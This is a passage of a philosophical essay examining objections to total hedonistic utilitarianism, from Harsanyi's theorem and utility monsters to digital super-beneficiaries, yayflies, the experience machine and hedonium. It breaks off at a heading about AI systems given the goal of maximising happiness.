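The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure how well off people are. Suppose Ann and Ben each have some amount of happiness, h, on a true scale, and that 36 units for certain is better for either of them than an even chance of 100 or nothing. A utility of √h would fit this, because √36 is 6 and the gamble's average utility is only (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. Total happiness is higher if Ann has 100 and Ben has 0 than if both have 36, by 100 to 72. But Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, is higher if both have 36, by 12 to 10. Someone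 could therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still deny that we should maximise total happiness. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's conclusion that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such".

John Weymark developed a related criticism, summarised in his *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), that utilitarianism needs cardinal utilities but the theory behind Harsanyi's numbers is ordinal. We could replace each person's utilities with any other numbers that keep the order, such as their cubes. The overall ranking would stay the same, but we would have to write it as a sum of cube roots. On this view, the simple addition in Harsanyi's formula comes from a convenient choice of numbers.

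Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" and "happiness" didn't refer to one definite scale. Harsanyi proposed a scale and then showed that utilitarianism is true on it, which is as much as anyone could ask. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". This defence helps some utilitarians, but it is harder for hedonists to use. If the amount of pleasure someone feels is a fact about their brain, as hedonists claim, then happiness already has its own scale, and hedonists still have to show that Harsanyi's numbers match it. To do that, they need the premise that a gamble is always better for someone when it offers more happiness on average, however badly it might turn out.

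Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap in another way, by imagining an observer who already ranks outcomes by total welfare, on a scale that doesn't depend on gambles. They assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while keeping to Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that the observer's welfare numbers must also work as utilities for gambles, and that anyone else who meets the conditions must maximise a weighted sum of those same numbers. This makes Harsanyi's position coherent, but the result depends mostly on the assumption about lotteries. If Ann and Ben's utility is √h, no such extension exists, so the proof excludes the case that worried Sen. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves a similar match between utilities based on gambles and a different kind of utility, due to Franz Alt. It treats the match as a possible reason for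 suspicion, because if the two notions shouldn't coincide, one of Harsanyi's axioms may be too strong.

Even if the scales match, the theorem does not determine the weights. Robbins's visitor, who claimed ten times as much satisfaction for his own caste, could admit that everyone feels the same, give his caste a weight of ten, and still satisfy every premise. To get equal weights, we need a further premise that it makes no difference who is who.

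The theorem also covers only a fixed population. It gives a fairly strong argument for adding up the gains and losses of people who will exist whatever we do, but no argument for creating more minds to increase the total.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require that everyone else be sacrificed to it.

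Suppose we have 1,000 loaves of bread, 100 hungry people and one monster. Each person gets 50 units of happiness from a first loaf and less from any others, while the monster gets 60 from every loaf. If each person gets one loaf and the monster gets the rest, the total is 5,000 + 54,000 = 59,000. If the monster gets everything, the total is 60,000. Maximising the total therefore means letting the people starve, because the monster enjoys each loaf slightly more than a hungry person enjoys a first one, and it never gets full.

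Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, shows how much this bottomless appetite matters. He imagines giants who get twice as much out of each pound of food as tiny humans do, but who eventually get full. The giants would have priority for a while, and then everyone else could eat too. Most people wouldn't object to that, just as they don't object to a hospital treating the sickest patients first. A monster is more alarming if it always benefits more from the next loaf than anyone else would.

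Nozick concluded that morality includes "side constraints", which forbid us to sacrifice one person for another's benefit. Barta objects that refusing to sacrifice anything can also be monstrous, as when someone lets a child drown in a shallow pond to keep their clothes dry. But a rule against sacrificing other people doesn't stop anyone from getting wet to save a child, so this objection misses Nozick's main point.

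Derek Parfit argued that we shouldn't put much trust in our reaction to the monster, because we can't imagine its life even dimly. To outweigh everyone else's losses, that life would have to be millions of times better than the best life we know of. Barta replies that a monster only has to be possible to be a problem for the theory, and that people may one day be able to build one.

### Super-beneficiaries

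In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe several ways a digital mind might become superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They call such a being a "super-beneficiary" because they find the term "utility monster" potentially offensive.

Digital minds might need much less energy than humans to stay alive. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life in total. If their lives were as pleasant as the human's, the digital minds would together get 120 times as much happiness from the same energy.

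Digital minds could also multiply quickly. Anyone with a spare computer could copy one exactly, so their population could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. A large population avoids Parfit's worry about imagining a single life of incredible quality, because each copy could be about as happy as we are. Shulman and Bostrom note that Parfit saw that large numbers could have the same effect as a utility monster.

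Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. At first, running a mind twice as fast would need about twice as much hardware, so speed alone would not produce more happiness per computer. But it would let a single mind keep benefiting from extra resources long after a human would have had enough. Such a mind would be a more realistic version of the utility monster, but only if we measure a pleasure's length by the subject's own time rather than by the clock.

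A digital mind might also feel better than we can. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution has given us stronger pains than pleasures because we can lose much more in a moment than we can gain. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of ever reproducing, and no single meal matters that much. Engineers could design minds that don't get bored and whose pleasures are as intense as our worst pains. The evolutionary argument assumes that stronger feelings go with stronger behaviour, but Berridge's experiments on wanting and liking are a reason to be careful about that assumption.

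The best size for a mind is uncertain too. A maximiser should build huge numbers of tiny minds if happiness grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, or a few giant minds if it grows faster. It would be quite a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

Shulman and Bostrom think that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. That is reasonable as a point about engineering, but for a hedonist every route depends on digital minds being able to feel pleasure.

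Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism would have us give digital super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once we are no longer useful. But they recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For the utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might still find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because future wealth could be so enormous. However, a strict maximiser would have no reason to offer the compromise unless it had something to gain, because in a future that rich, the missing 0.01% could contain more happiness than everyone alive today has. Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise on other grounds, such as uncertainty about morality and the wish to avoid conflict.

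People who reject utilitarianism would face some of the same problems. If a government paid every citizen an equal basic income and counted digital minds as citizens, rapid copying could reduce each share to less than a human needs to live on. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, and argue that we would accept similar limits on human reproduction if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes.

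### The repugnant conclusion

Even without super-beneficiaries, large populations cause a problem for simple addition. Suppose ten billion people each have a wonderful life worth 80 units, for a total of 800 billion. Eighty trillion people with lives worth 0.01 each would have the same total, so with even one more such person, their world would be better by simple addition. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Simple addition also counts a life at 0.01 the same whether it is faintly pleasant throughout or full of joys and miseries that almost cancel out.

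The conclusion is hard to avoid because a series of reasonable-looking steps leads to it. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) starts with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each. Most people would think it better to have two million people with 999,999 units each, since there are twice as many of them and they are almost as happy. We can then double the population again and take another unit from each person, and so on until everyone has one unit. The total rises at every step except the last, which leaves it unchanged. Anyone who prefers the original million people has to say that at least one step was a mistake, or that a long series of improvements can make things worse.

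### Insects bred for joy

In Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, a scientist breeds "yayflies", insects with brains redesigned for bliss. The larvae eat kelp, and the adults have no mouths. They lay their eggs and spend their last few hours flying towards the horizon in ecstasy. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses them in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025) to test utilitarianism. He takes a human lifetime's pleasure as one unit and makes four assumptions:

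- There is a 0.1% chance that yayflies feel anything.
- If they do, each one gets a millionth of a human lifetime's pleasure.
- Producing 100 million of them a day costs as much as keeping one person alive.
- A human lives for 100,000 days, which is deliberately generous.

Over one human lifetime, the expected pleasure from the insects is

0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

Schwitzgebel puts the insects' total at a thousand units, but his own figures come to ten thousand. Both totals are far more than the human's one unit.

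A millionth of a lifetime of 100,000 days is 2.4 hours, so the calculation assumes that a gnat gets about as much pleasure in its few hours of adult life as an average person does in the same time. That is a lot for such a small brain, even one built for intense pleasure. But if the gnat's pleasure is a thousand times weaker, the expected total is still 10, which is enough to favour the insects.

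Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" is that we should prefer a huge population of insects to a smaller human one. He accepts it in principle, as long as the insects would have more pleasure in total. In practice, he thinks we should keep humans around for now. Many insects die soon after hatching, so their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure, and we don't yet know how to improve those lives. Humanity's survival might also allow far more happy minds to exist later. But this reasoning protects people mainly because they are useful. Sebo expects the best future population to consist either of many more, much smaller beings or of far fewer, much larger ones.

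Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, think his practical advice is milder than his principles. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined capacity would be over a thousand times that of all humanity. They ask whether we should save a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants from a runaway trolley. They take no side on whether to accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

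Sebo extends the problem to microbes. Even if a microbe is very unlikely to feel anything, a large enough number of them could have more expected pleasure than we do. He calls this "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle in which a mugger keeps promising larger rewards until even a tiny chance of getting one seems to justify handing over your money. We could avoid the problem by ignoring very small probabilities, but a driver who did that would never wear a seat belt, because the risk of a crash on each trip is tiny, even though it adds up over many trips.

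A reader's comment on *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* argues that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough to escape these problems, because many other moral theories also hold that promoting welfare is very important. But someone can think this and still give people's rights priority, or deny that creating new happy beings matters as much as helping existing ones. The insects are a much greater threat to a theory based only on total welfare.

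### Suffering that pleasure can't offset

Another character in Beauman's novel suggests simulating a yayfly on a computer and multiplying its pleasure by a trillion trillion trillion trillion, which would supposedly offset all the suffering there has ever been. If we simply add up pleasure and suffering, this could be true. But the simulation does nothing for a child who died in agony, and many people find it hard to believe that a simulated insect's bliss could make up for what happened to her.

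One response is that some suffering is so bad that no finite amount of pleasure can outweigh it. On this view, we would first choose the outcome with the least extreme suffering, and consider pleasure and milder pain only to break ties. This rules out torturing one person to give trillions of insects bliss, or letting a monster torture people for its own enjoyment.

The drawback is that we have to draw a line somewhere. Suppose pleasure can outweigh pain at level 70 but not at level 71. Enough pleasure could then make up for a billion people spending years at level 70, but not for one person spending a minute at level 71. Blurring the line makes it unclear what we should do in many cases near it, and still leaves a huge difference between pains on either side.

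Risk makes the view even harder to accept. Every car journey slightly increases the chance that someone will burn to death. If no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme suffering, none can outweigh even a small increase in the chance of such suffering, so a family should never drive to the beach for fun. We could ignore such small chances, but with billions of journeys a year, some terrible crashes are practically certain. The view also seems to imply that it would be better if all life ended painlessly tomorrow, however happy most of it was, because that would prevent all future agony.

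A less extreme option is to put an upper limit on the value of pleasure. For example, n units of pleasure could be worth 100n / (n + 100). The first 100 units are then worth 50, the next 100 only about 17, and no amount is worth more than 100. Suffering worth −101 could never be offset, but a small chance of such suffering could be. The problem is that the value of making someone happy then depends on how much happiness there is elsewhere. If we discovered billions of happy people in a distant galaxy, it would become less important to cheer up a lonely neighbour.

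### People as containers

A different objection is that utilitarians treat people as containers for happiness. If only the amount of happiness matters, it makes no difference whose life it is in. Suppose we could painlessly replace Ben with a slightly happier stranger, without upsetting anybody. The total would go up, so the replacement would be an improvement. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressures to encourage this kind of replacement among digital minds, as owners delete old ones to make room for newer versions.

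The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that utilitarians don't have to treat people as interchangeable. They can value each person's happiness separately, rather than valuing only the total. If we swap one £10 note for another, we have no reason to miss the first. But if two children are drowning and we can save only one, we should still regret the loss of the other, even if we made the right choice. A utilitarian can care about Ann for Ann's sake and Ben for Ben's, and use the sum only to decide what to do when their interests conflict.

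This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must see people as mere containers. But it changes utilitarians' attitudes without changing their decisions. If the sum still determines what we should do, we should feed the monster and replace Ben, though we should also regret it. Most people who raise the objection think that replacing Ben would be wrong, and Chappell's distinction alone doesn't imply that it would be.

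Critics could go further and refuse to add up different people's gains and losses at all, arguing that nobody experiences the total, so it isn't a benefit to anyone. But they would then lose the obvious reason to save five strangers instead of one. A compromise is to add up harms only when they are similar in size, so that five deaths outweigh one death but no number of mild headaches does. This fits many people's judgements, but it needs another line between harms that are similar enough and harms that aren't. A long series of steps, each to a slightly smaller harm affecting many more people, can cross that line, much as Sebo's series of populations leads from a million happy people to the repugnant conclusion.

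### The utilitarian's replies

Utilitarians can point out that other theories of population also have bad implications. If we judge populations by their average happiness, adding a billion people in agony at −90 to ten billion at −100 counts as an improvement, because it raises the average to about −99. On another view, we should make people happy but have no reason to create more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Weaker versions, which give existing people extra weight but still count future ones, avoid this problem but allow enough future minds to outweigh us.

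These problems show that we can't reject simple addition just because it has a repugnant implication, since its rivals have repugnant implications too. But the problems don't show that simple addition has the fewest. Sebo would rather accept the repugnant conclusion than give up the parts of utilitarianism that lead to it, and he acknowledges that others may disagree.

His other reply is that we should expect some true moral conclusions to seem wrong to us. We are biased towards ourselves, our own species and the status quo, and we are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers. When we try to imagine 80 trillion lives that are barely worth living, we probably picture one dreary life and perhaps a crowd in the background, so we learn little about 80 trillion lives from our reaction.

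This weakens the repugnant conclusion as an objection. But if we can't trust our judgement about huge populations, we also can't trust our judgement that each step in Sebo's series is an improvement, because the populations soon become too large to imagine. The utilitarian would then have to rely on arguments such as Harsanyi's, which doesn't apply to populations of different sizes.

Some doubts about addition arise with only two people. Many people would rather Ann and Ben had 36 units of happiness each than that Ann had 100 and Ben had none. A utilitarian can reply that they are treating happiness like money, which usually does less for people who already have a lot, whereas the 100 units of happiness already allow for that. This could explain why equal shares seem better, but people who understand the point can still prefer them, because none of Ann's 100 units benefit Ben.

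## Experience machines and matter arranged for pleasure

Even if total happiness is a definite quantity, it could be the wrong thing to maximise. Nozick, who imagined the utility monster, also devised the most famous test of this, the experience machine.

### The experience machine

Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or falling in love. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If only pleasure mattered, we would have no reason to refuse a sufficiently pleasant machine.

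Refusing to enter the machine doesn't by itself refute hedonism. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, calls hedonism "prudential" when it is a theory of what is good for a person. Someone can believe this theory and still stay out of the machine, because people often choose things that are worse for them. A mother might want to bring up her real children even if she would be happier in the machine. People may also doubt that the machine would work, even when asked to assume that it would.

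Another possible explanation is status quo bias, our tendency to prefer the situation we are already in. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave. In the scenario where they were really prisoners, most chose to stay. They divided roughly evenly when they were really rich artists in Monaco, or when they were told little about their real lives.

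The even split among these students suggests that status quo bias explains a good part of the refusals in Nozick's story, but not all of them. Most should have left if people cared about reality above almost everything else, and most should have stayed in every version if people just preferred what they were used to. Students who chose to leave for a life they knew little about had no promise of more pleasure, so many of them probably cared about living in the real world. A better test would ask the same people both questions, because someone who would neither enter nor leave may just dislike change, while someone who would refuse to enter and also choose to leave seems to value reality.

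In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. More people were willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to plug into the machine, and more still would take one that improved their general functioning. The tank and electrodes evidently put some people off. But people who take a pill can also keep their real jobs and friends, so they keep much of what Nozick thought we would miss in the machine.

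The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which someone has clearly refused the machine. Phoebe, a physicist with a loving family and a theory that may win her a Nobel Prize, has signed a public statement that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her, puts her in one, and leaves her family with an unconscious android they can't tell from her. She now has more pleasure and less pain, but her physics is wrong and the people she loves are simulated dolls. Most of us will agree with Wendell, who watches from across the street and wants to break her out.

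Carlsmith reacts mainly to Allan overriding Phoebe's refusal, and less to whether her life has become worse. The case therefore counts more against total hedonistic utilitarianism, under which Allan should go ahead if total happiness rises, than against hedonism about what is good for Phoebe. A utilitarian will reply that people who kidnap neighbours for the neighbours' own good nearly always do harm, and that we are right to be horrified by them. That is true, but Wendell's objection doesn't seem to depend on how often such kidnappings do harm.

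Yudkowsky gives a less violent example in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock once told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that real research would be much less fun than the pills. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and the discoverer enjoys it. He doesn't think achievements matter apart from anyone's experience. For example, he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room if nobody ever saw them. He also cares whether people reach a good outcome by their own efforts, even if they would never notice that someone else had arranged it.

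Hedonists sometimes answer that people like Yudkowsky refuse the pill because refusing makes them happier. He points out that we can value something even when it isn't our only reason for acting. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values the pain relief, but he may mainly want to finish the piece. To reduce every value to happiness, a hedonist has to show that happiness is the only consequence people care about in every decision, which is much harder than showing that it plays some part in most decisions.

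One reader of the essay doubted that the pill could work, because anyone who took it would search their memory for the discovery and find nothing. The chemist would then have to add a false memory, which would make the pill an experience machine.

### From the machine to hedonium

A person in an experience machine still has something like a life, but a maximiser would have no reason to keep either unless they helped to produce pleasure. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers what a civilisation could make instead out of "computronium", meaning matter turned into the most advanced computing hardware. Hedonium is computronium that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium is the equivalent for pain. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, Shulman introduced the term "hedonium", and some people call the same thing "utilitronium",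 although that word can also cover matter arranged for other goals, such as satisfying preferences.

Total hedonists seem committed to hedonium by a short series of steps:

1. An outcome is better if it contains a larger balance of pleasure over displeasure, whatever else it contains.
2. A computer running the right program could feel pleasure.
3. Energy is limited, so the total depends on how much pleasure we get from each joule.
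4. Living things get very little. The Sun gives out vastly more energy than all life on Earth uses, and animals' nervous systems use only part of that. Advanced computers could run the same nervous systems for much less.
5. Engineers could then remove whatever these minds contain that doesn't contribute to pleasure, and get still more from each joule.

Once technology is good enough, energy spent on people will produce less pleasure than it could elsewhere. Suppose we have 1,000 units of energy, and each gives 1 unit of happiness if we use it for human lives and 10,000 if we use it for hedonium. If we make only hedonium, the total is 10,000,000. If we set aside 1% of the energy for people, they get 10 units of happiness and we lose 100,000 units from the hedonium.

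Someone who thinks that computers can't feel pleasure will reject the second step. This doesn't help much, because engineers might be able to grow living tissue that does the same job, like the mouse brains in jars. Total hedonism would favour human lives only if they happened to be the most efficient source of pleasure, and we didn't evolve to be that. A total hedonist who hopes that hedonium is impossible also has to explain why they don't hope it is possible.

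### Whether pain costs as much as pleasure

For a total hedonist, Shulman argues, the value of colonising the galaxy would depend almost entirely on how much hedonium and dolorium it led to. If H is the amount of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and D is the amount of pain that dolorium produces per joule, the balance is roughly

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

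Suppose a civilisation spends 60 units of energy on hedonium and 40 on dolorium. If H, the pleasure per unit of energy, and D, the suffering per unit of energy, are both 1, the balance is 60 − 40 = 20. If D is 2, the balance is 60 − 80 = −20, which is worse than the zero balance of an empty galaxy.

A reader of Shulman's essay suggested that people might threaten to make dolorium to extort resources from a faction of hedonists. Such threats would be most likely in futures where powerful groups wanted hedonium, so dolorium and hedonium might tend to appear together. The same reader expected a competitive future to contain little of either, because groups that spent their resources on bliss would lose out to groups that spent them on spreading.

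Shulman's default assumption is that H equals D. If pleasure has to be connected to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, pain presumably does too, so neither should need more computing than the other. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, but engineers wouldn't have to reproduce that imbalance.

A commenter called Gwern argued that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a nerve can easily cause horrific pain but not great pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution connected pain to certain nerves because the body can detect damage at a particular spot, whereas it is harder to detect what is good for an animal. Artificial minds could have different connections. Gwern then suggested that a mind with true beliefs about the world would be satisfied only if the world were in good order, which takes a lot of energy to arrange.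 That might be so for well-informed minds, but hedonium doesn't need true beliefs about anything.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) thinks we can't yet say what the equation H = D means. He asks us to compare the energy needed for a "fearon", a unit of fear, with the energy needed for a "pridon", a unit of pride. The question has no answer until we know how much fear counts as one unit. Edgeworth's just noticeable differences won't help much, because a machine designed to pass through as many of them as possible might not feel any more than we do. Knutsson also points out that Shulman compares only the energy the finished hardware uses. Even if H and D were equal, dolorium might be easier to design and build.

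Magnus Vinding goes further in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He observes that Shulman assumes the symmetry instead of arguing for it, and that some philosophers have viewed pleasure very differently. According to some followers of Epicurus, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so nothing is better than being entirely undisturbed. If they are right, hedonium is no better than a stone, because a stone is also undisturbed. Vinding cites an experienced meditator who reports many states of intense bliss but denies that pleasure is something positive. Other people who have felt great joy would disagree, and it is hard to see how introspection could settle the matter.

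Vinding argues that even if the strongest pleasure were as intense as the strongest pain, it wouldn't follow that the pleasure could make up for the pain. Shulman imagines pleasures so great that, combined with terrible pains, they would be "satisfying on balance". This is easy to accept when the same person feels both and afterwards says it was worth it, but much harder when the pleasure and the pain are in different minds, like the simulated insect's bliss and the child's agony.

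Knutsson notes that it is an open question whether the most efficient way to maximise total pleasure is to make each experience more intense or to make a larger number of mild ones. The most efficient hedonium might therefore consist of countless faintly pleasant moments and no ecstasy.

### Pleasure without happy lives

People who look forward to a vast and happy future usually imagine it full of people, perhaps living inside computers, who make friends, learn things and fall in love. At present, the way to create more pleasure is to improve creatures' lives, because only living creatures feel it. Advanced technology could make it possible to create pleasure without improving any creature's life.

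After months of worry, a mother hears that her daughter has recovered from a serious illness. It is one of the happiest minutes of her life. A maximiser could simulate that minute on its own, with the memories already in place, and run it again and again, although nobody had been ill or recovered. If a simpler experience gave more pleasure for the same amount of computing, the maximiser would replace the simulated mother with that.

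Company might also take too much computation. If 1,000 simulated people all know one another, each needs a mental picture of the other 999, which makes 999,000 pictures. People who each live alone on an island need none of these. The islanders might be a little less happy, but a maximiser could make up for this by creating more of them, or by adjusting them so that they didn't mind being alone.

Hedonists can reply that pleasure may require consciousness, and that consciousness may require much of what makes up a life, such as plans, beliefs and a sense of time. The looped minute would then contain no pleasure, and the maximiser would have to create real lives. This could be true, but relying on it to defend hedonism is inconsistent with hedonism. An economist might say that only economic growth matters, but admit that we should stop pursuing it if it ever made people worse off. She cares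 about how people fare, even if growth always helps them. Similarly, someone who would reject the looped minute even if it turned out to be the best source of pleasure cares about more than pleasure.

A hedonist could instead say that pleasure is valuable only as part of a life. This avoids the loop, but if a life adds something that makes the pleasure in it worth having, it is hard to maintain that pleasure is the only good. The pleasures of some animals might also stop counting, depending on how much a life has to include. The most consistent response is to accept that the looped minute is as good as any other equally pleasant minute, and to prefer any more efficient replacement.

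### In favour of optimised pleasure

Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, but he thinks people are too quick to sneer at hedonium. We picture it from the outside, as rows of humming machines or a rat twitching on a drip. If we could feel what the machines felt, he writes, we would find "something of sublimity and energy and boundlessness", full of laughter, victory and love. This is a useful correction, because a world that looks dull from the outside can be wonderful to live in.

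However, Carlsmith is describing the most intense pleasure, and Knutsson's point is that hedonium might be nothing like that. The description also draws on victory and love, which we normally value partly because someone has won something or loves someone. If we imagine the same warmth without anything to be warm about, it is less obviously sublime.

Another argument is that people who reject hedonium confuse value with things that usually accompany it. A child who has only ever seen pennies learns that a bigger pile buys more sweets. He may then choose a large pile of pennies over a small pile of pound coins, although he wants sweets as much as ever. Similarly, the argument goes, we are so used to getting happiness from variety, company and human bodies that we want these even when they add no happiness. If you would rather spend an hour at the beach and an hour by a waterfall than two hours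 at the beach, you are probably imagining that the change of scene would make the second hour more enjoyable. If we stipulate that it wouldn't, you may have no reason to prefer the change.

This probably explains some of our reluctance. But the case for hedonium also requires the claim that the value of a future is the sum of the values of its moments. Defenders have argued that value can depend only on experiences, because a complete description of everyone's experiences leaves nothing out. Even if experiences determine everything that matters, the value of the whole needn't be the sum of their separate values. A list of notes fully describes a tune, yet we can't judge the tune by scoring each note separately and adding the scores. Someone who values variety could say the same of a life.

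The defenders also tend to define the pleasantness of a moment by how much you would like to live it again. That shows which moments you would choose for yourself, but not whether you would want to fill the universe with them. Someone who would happily relive one perfect evening for ever might not want it to replace everybody else. If the argument did work, it would give designers a reason to make hedonium the goal of a well-behaved AI.

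Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, a philosopher who defends hedonism, makes the more ambitious argument that we can observe the goodness of pleasure directly, as we observe the redness of a red patch in our own visual experience. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of human experiences. After colours, sounds and smells, two qualities are left, which the scientist can describe only as good and bad. According to Rawlette, our idea of intrinsic goodness comes from this experience of goodness. She holds that pleasure is good in itself by definition, and that nothing can be good in itself without such a feeling.

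Rawlette supports this with evidence that badness is a separate part of pain. Some patients on morphine say they still feel the pain but it no longer bothers them. The surgeon Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet through leprosy. The sensors warned them when they were injuring themselves, but they often carried on, and one of Brand's colleagues concluded that the signal had to hurt. Rawlette infers that pain motivates us through a feeling that is bad in itself. The morphine cases suggest that we can separate the unpleasantness of pain from the rest of the sensation. But someone who thinks pain is unpleasant because we want it to stop can explain them equally well by saying that morphine removes that desire.

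Carlsmith is willing to grant that pleasure has a distinctive feeling and that we know this feeling directly. He denies that this tells us what is valuable. A nihilist, who believes that nothing is really good or bad, can agree that a hot bath feels good and that she couldn't be mistaken about the feeling, because she is only describing her experience. If goodness is a property beyond the natural world, knowing how the bath feels doesn't tell us whether it has that property. Carlsmith points out that if goodness had been attached to eating bricks instead, our experience of the bath would have been the same.

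Rawlette avoids this problem by identifying goodness with the feeling itself, so there is no extra property to detect. But her argument then depends entirely on that definition. Carlsmith argues that we may be directly aware of how pleasure feels, but we aren't directly aware that "good" means "feels like that". Wendell, who thinks Allan did something terrible to Phoebe, has no reason to accept a definition on which Phoebe's pleasure is the only good thing in the story.

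Rawlette replies that it would be incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way, and that this shows a connection between the concepts of pleasure and goodness. Perhaps it does, but the connection would only establish that pleasure is good in at least one way. Friendship and freedom could still be good in themselves, and hedonium is the best use of the universe only if they aren't or if they count for very little.

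### Could hedonium be simple?

All these arguments assume that hedonium would be happy. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong (2015) begins *Hedonium's semantic problem* with the simplest design he can think of, a program that sets a counter labelled "My_happiness" as high as possible and repeats that it has ultimate happiness. Suppose the English words "happiness" and "suffering" then swapped meanings. If the label made the program happy, a universe full of such programs would go from bliss to agony without any change to the computers.

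The obvious conclusion is that labels don't make anything happy. Armstrong generalises this with an example about Napoleon. A simulation of Napoleon's brain commands troops in a virtual battle, while an identical brain forms by chance out of the radiation from a black hole and lasts for a day. Both go through the same steps, but only the simulated Napoleon's thoughts correspond to something around him and help him predict what will happen in his virtual world. Armstrong holds that only those thoughts mean anything.

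Armstrong concludes that hedonium would need enough structure to determine what its states are about. Suppose a happy experience includes a fond memory. If we relabelled the program's "memory" as "spatula", an outsider should still be able to tell that it was a memory from how the program stored, recalled and used it. The same applies to expectations. A real expectation can turn out to be right or wrong, but in a loop that repeats exactly, it turns out the same way every time. He suspects that it would then no longer be an expectation.

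If an agent is happy partly because it could go and explore, making trillions of identical copies creates another problem, because the agent can't explore a universe that other copies have already filled. Armstrong thinks that once we have included everything an agent needs to be truly happy, we will have created a world of complex agents with varied and extremely happy lives. He probably wouldn't object to that, but he doubts that "hedonium" is the right word for it.

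Readers objected that the accidental Napoleon reasons well from the information he has, and that his day would feel the same as the real one. They also objected that Armstrong's conditions for thoughts to have meaning may not be the conditions for feeling pleasure. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, has proposed that a state is conscious when it is available to the whole system for attention and control, and appears as part of a present situation. If such conditions are right, they set a minimum level of complexity and so limit how much pleasure we can fit into a given space. They don't rule hedonium out, and an animal might meet them. Armstrong answered that the minimum should be higher than the complexity of a human mind, because the mind also needs a sufficiently complex environment.

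The objection about pleasure seems right. If neuropathic pain can be real without being about anything in the world, pleasure presumably can be too. Armstrong's argument is much stronger for happiness about something, such as a daughter's recovery, because that happiness depends on having thoughts with the right meaning. On an attitudinal theory, hedonium would need a mind capable of enjoying or wanting its own sensations, but that mind could be far simpler than a person with memories and plans.

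Illusionists about consciousness would go further and treat hedonium as an engineering problem. Illusionism, which the philosopher Keith Frankish defends, holds that pain is a certain pattern of activity, with its usual effects on attention, learning, behaviour and what we say about ourselves. Illusionists accept that a burn hurts, but deny that the hurting is something private and indescribable that the brain generates in addition to its physical activity. They expect consciousness to be explained as life was. Biologists once looked for a vital spark that made matter alive, but found only that living things grow, reproduce and keep themselves in working order.

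If they are right, anyone who built a system with the right pattern would have created pleasure, and there would be no further question of whether the system really felt anything. Nobody has produced even a blueprint for such a system. Engineers would first need to know what happens in a brain when someone judges that they are enjoying themselves, and neuroscientists are far from a detailed answer.

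They would also have to decide which parts of the pattern matter. People in pleasure smile, relax, want the experience to continue, remember it fondly and describe it as good. Many animals can't do all of these things, and few of us would conclude that their pleasures don't count. But if we remove too many items from the list, we are left with something like Armstrong's counter. Someone who believes in a private inner feeling can say that the right list is whichever one produces it, even if we never find out which that is, but illusionists can't, because they don't believe the feeling exists.

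They have to explain instead what about the pattern makes pleasure worth having, and there may be more than one reasonable answer. One engineer might count any tendency to continue an experience as pleasure, while another also requires memory and some self-awareness. If the first filled a warehouse with tiny circuits and reported an enormous total, the second could report zero for the same warehouse. If there is no further fact about which engineer is right, hedonium would be easy to build only because its builders had chosen what to call pleasure, and the total would not be the definite quantity that the case for hedonium assumed.

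## AI systems given the goal of maximising happiness

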